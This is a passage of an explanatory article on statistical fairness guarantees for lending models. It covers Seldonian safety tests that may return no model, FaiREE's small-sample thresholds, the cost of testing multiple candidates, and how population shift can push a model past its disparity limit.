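| Business records, recall and accuracy | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |

On Adult, each of four overlapping groups needed an approval rate of at least 80% of the overall rate. The unconstrained network violated this limit by 0.075. Splitting the data brought the models closer to compliance on three of the four datasets but made no difference on the business records, which had more than 16 limits. Cotter and colleagues made the Adult and COMPAS networks larger than the tasks needed so that they would overfit. These results therefore probably overstate how much splitting helps simpler models.

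The split also raised the error rate on those three datasets. On Adult and COMPAS, ordinary constrained training was as accurate on test data as training without a limit, so the extra errors probably come mostly from fitting the model on half as much data.

Splitting the data does not add a safety margin, because training still adjusts the multipliers to meet the limit itself. Xue and colleagues point out that this kind of method does not let the user control the probability of exceeding the limit.

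### A test that can reject the model

Thomas and colleagues control that probability by letting the training algorithm return no model at all. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019) presents the approach, which they had set out earlier in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017). For a limit on disparity, a typical version works as follows:

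1. Set part of the data aside for a safety test.
2. Train a candidate model on the rest.
3. Use the held-out data to calculate an upper confidence bound, a number that falls below the true disparity at most 5% of the time.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is no higher than δ. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

Suppose the held-out data contain 4,000 people from each group and the candidate approves 30% of group A and 27% of group B. The measured disparity is 0.03, its standard error is 0.010, and the upper bound is 0.03 + 1.645 × 0.010, or about 0.047. With a tolerance of 0.05, the candidate passes. A candidate with rates of 30% and 26% would have a measured disparity of 0.04, which is within the tolerance, but it would fail because its upper bound is 0.056.

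This bound uses the normal approximation, which is reliable only for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider bound that is valid for any sample size. With it, the first candidate's bound would be 0.057, so that candidate would fail too. A candidate with a measured disparity of 0.03 would need about 7,500 people per group to pass, compared with about 2,800 under the normal approximation. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on approximate bounds quasi-Seldonian.

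If a lender keeps testing new candidates after one fails, the guarantee weakens. If ten models all have disparities slightly above the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The method in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) therefore stops after one failed candidate.

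The 95% guarantee means that the algorithm returns a non-compliant model in at most 5% of all runs, counting "No Solution Found" as compliant. Among the runs that do return a model, the share that exceed the limit can be higher than 5%. If 100 lenders each test a candidate with a true disparity of 0.051, up to about five will pass on average, and every one that passes will exceed the limit.

A rejection may mean that no suitable model exists or only that the lender has too little data. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) notes that success may be impossible when the tolerance, the permitted chance of failure and the dataset are all small. An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would meet the guarantee but be useless, so *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) also calls for consistency. This means that if a suitable model exists,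 the chance of returning one should approach 100% as the data grow.

Thomas and colleagues suggest going back to the existing way of making decisions when the safety test rejects a new model. For a lender, that could mean keeping an old model with a disparity of 0.12. The test therefore protects applicants from a bad replacement but not from a bad existing model.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but cannot regulate a model that someone else has trained. A lender could still apply the safety test to a purchased model, but only to accept or reject it.

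### FaiREE's guarantee for small samples

Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, start from any finished model and adjust its thresholds. For demographic parity, their method has four steps:

1. Score a separate sample and sort the scores within each group.
2. Treat each pair of scores, one from each group, as a possible pair of thresholds.
3. Calculate the probability that each pair's true disparity exceeds δ in either direction, and discard the pair if this probability is above α.
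4. Choose the remaining pair with the lowest estimated error rate.

The third step works for any distribution of scores. Suppose the threshold for a group is the 350th lowest of 500 scores. The share of that group's population with lower scores averages 350/501, or about 70%, and the theory of sorted samples gives the probability of any deviation from that average.

Li and colleagues show that some pair will survive if each group in the sample has at least

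log(α/2)/log(1 − δ)

people. With δ and α both at 0.05, this is only 72. But the pair that is certain to survive at this size uses the highest score in each group as the threshold, and so approves almost nobody. Even with 500 people per group, no pair that approves about 30% of both groups would survive, because equal expected rates would still leave about an 8% chance of a true gap above 0.05 in one direction or the other. The method would have to approve about 20% or fewer, or 80% or more. Approving 30% takes about 650 people per group if the expected rates are equal, and more if they differ.

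Choosing the best of many surviving pairs also weakens the guarantee, for the same reason that testing several candidates does. Li and colleagues keep the overall chance of failure at 5% by dividing that 5% equally among the candidates, which requires a larger sample.

The FaiREE experiments limited the gap in equal opportunity instead of D. They compared FaiREE with FairBayes, which has no margin for sampling error. The gaps in the table are 95th percentiles over repeated runs, so a method with a gap below the tolerance met the limit in at least 95% of runs.

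| Data | Tolerance | Gap, FairBayes | Gap, FaiREE | Accuracy, FairBayes | Accuracy, FaiREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 1,000 cases | 0.08 | 0.265 | 0.073 | 66.3% | 62.1% |
| German credit | 0.07 | 0.160 | 0.066 | 72.2% | 71.7% |
| COMPAS | 0.07 | 0.145 | 0.066 | 65.8% | 65.4% |
| Adult | 0.07 | 0.140 | 0.065 | 84.7% | 84.5% |

FaiREE met the tolerance on all four datasets and lost at most half a percentage point of accuracy on the three real ones. However, the comparison may be unfair to FairBayes. FairBayes's average gap on Adult barely changed when the tolerance doubled, from 0.107 at a tolerance of 0.07 to 0.104 at 0.14, and sampling error cannot explain this.

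FaiREE and the Seldonian test both require a sample drawn independently from the population the model will serve. FaiREE also requires each applicant's group at the time of the decision, because it uses a separate threshold for each group, which carries legal risks. The Seldonian test requires group membership only for the people in the held-out data, so it can check a model that never uses group membership.

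### When the population changes

A model can exceed its limit when the applicants change, even if it treats each individual as it did before. For example, if a model approves 50% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed applicants in both groups, the gap between the groups' overall approval rates grows when their shares of self-employed applicants differ more.

| | Salaried, group A | Salaried, group B | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | D |
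|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the test | 60% | 45% | 38% | 33.5% | 0.045 |
| Applicants a year later | 60% | 30% | 38% | 29% | 0.090 |

A large enough test would have correctly passed this model at the time, with high confidence. A safety margin for sampling error would not have helped, because the margin shrinks as the lender tests more people, while the shift stays at 0.045.

PUFFLE's results on US income are some evidence on whether the limit holds for new people, because the researchers tested the models on different states from the ones they trained on. Average disparity usually stayed within the target δ, but it was often far below it, which left a margin for differences between states that a model trained to land exactly on δ would not have had.

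*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022), which Li and colleagues cite, presents a Seldonian method that addresses changes in the population. Any guarantee that covers such changes has to assume something about what form they can take, because a sample of past applicants can't rule out every possible one.

A lender can also keep measuring D after it starts using the model, without waiting to see who repays. But if the true disparity has risen to 0.09, the lender needs about 750 new applicants from each group to have a 50% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that it is above 0.05. With 100 applicants per group each month, collecting them would take more than seven months.

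Testing each month's applicants separately would not solve the problem. Each test would be weak, and a model whose true disparity was exactly 0.05 would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.
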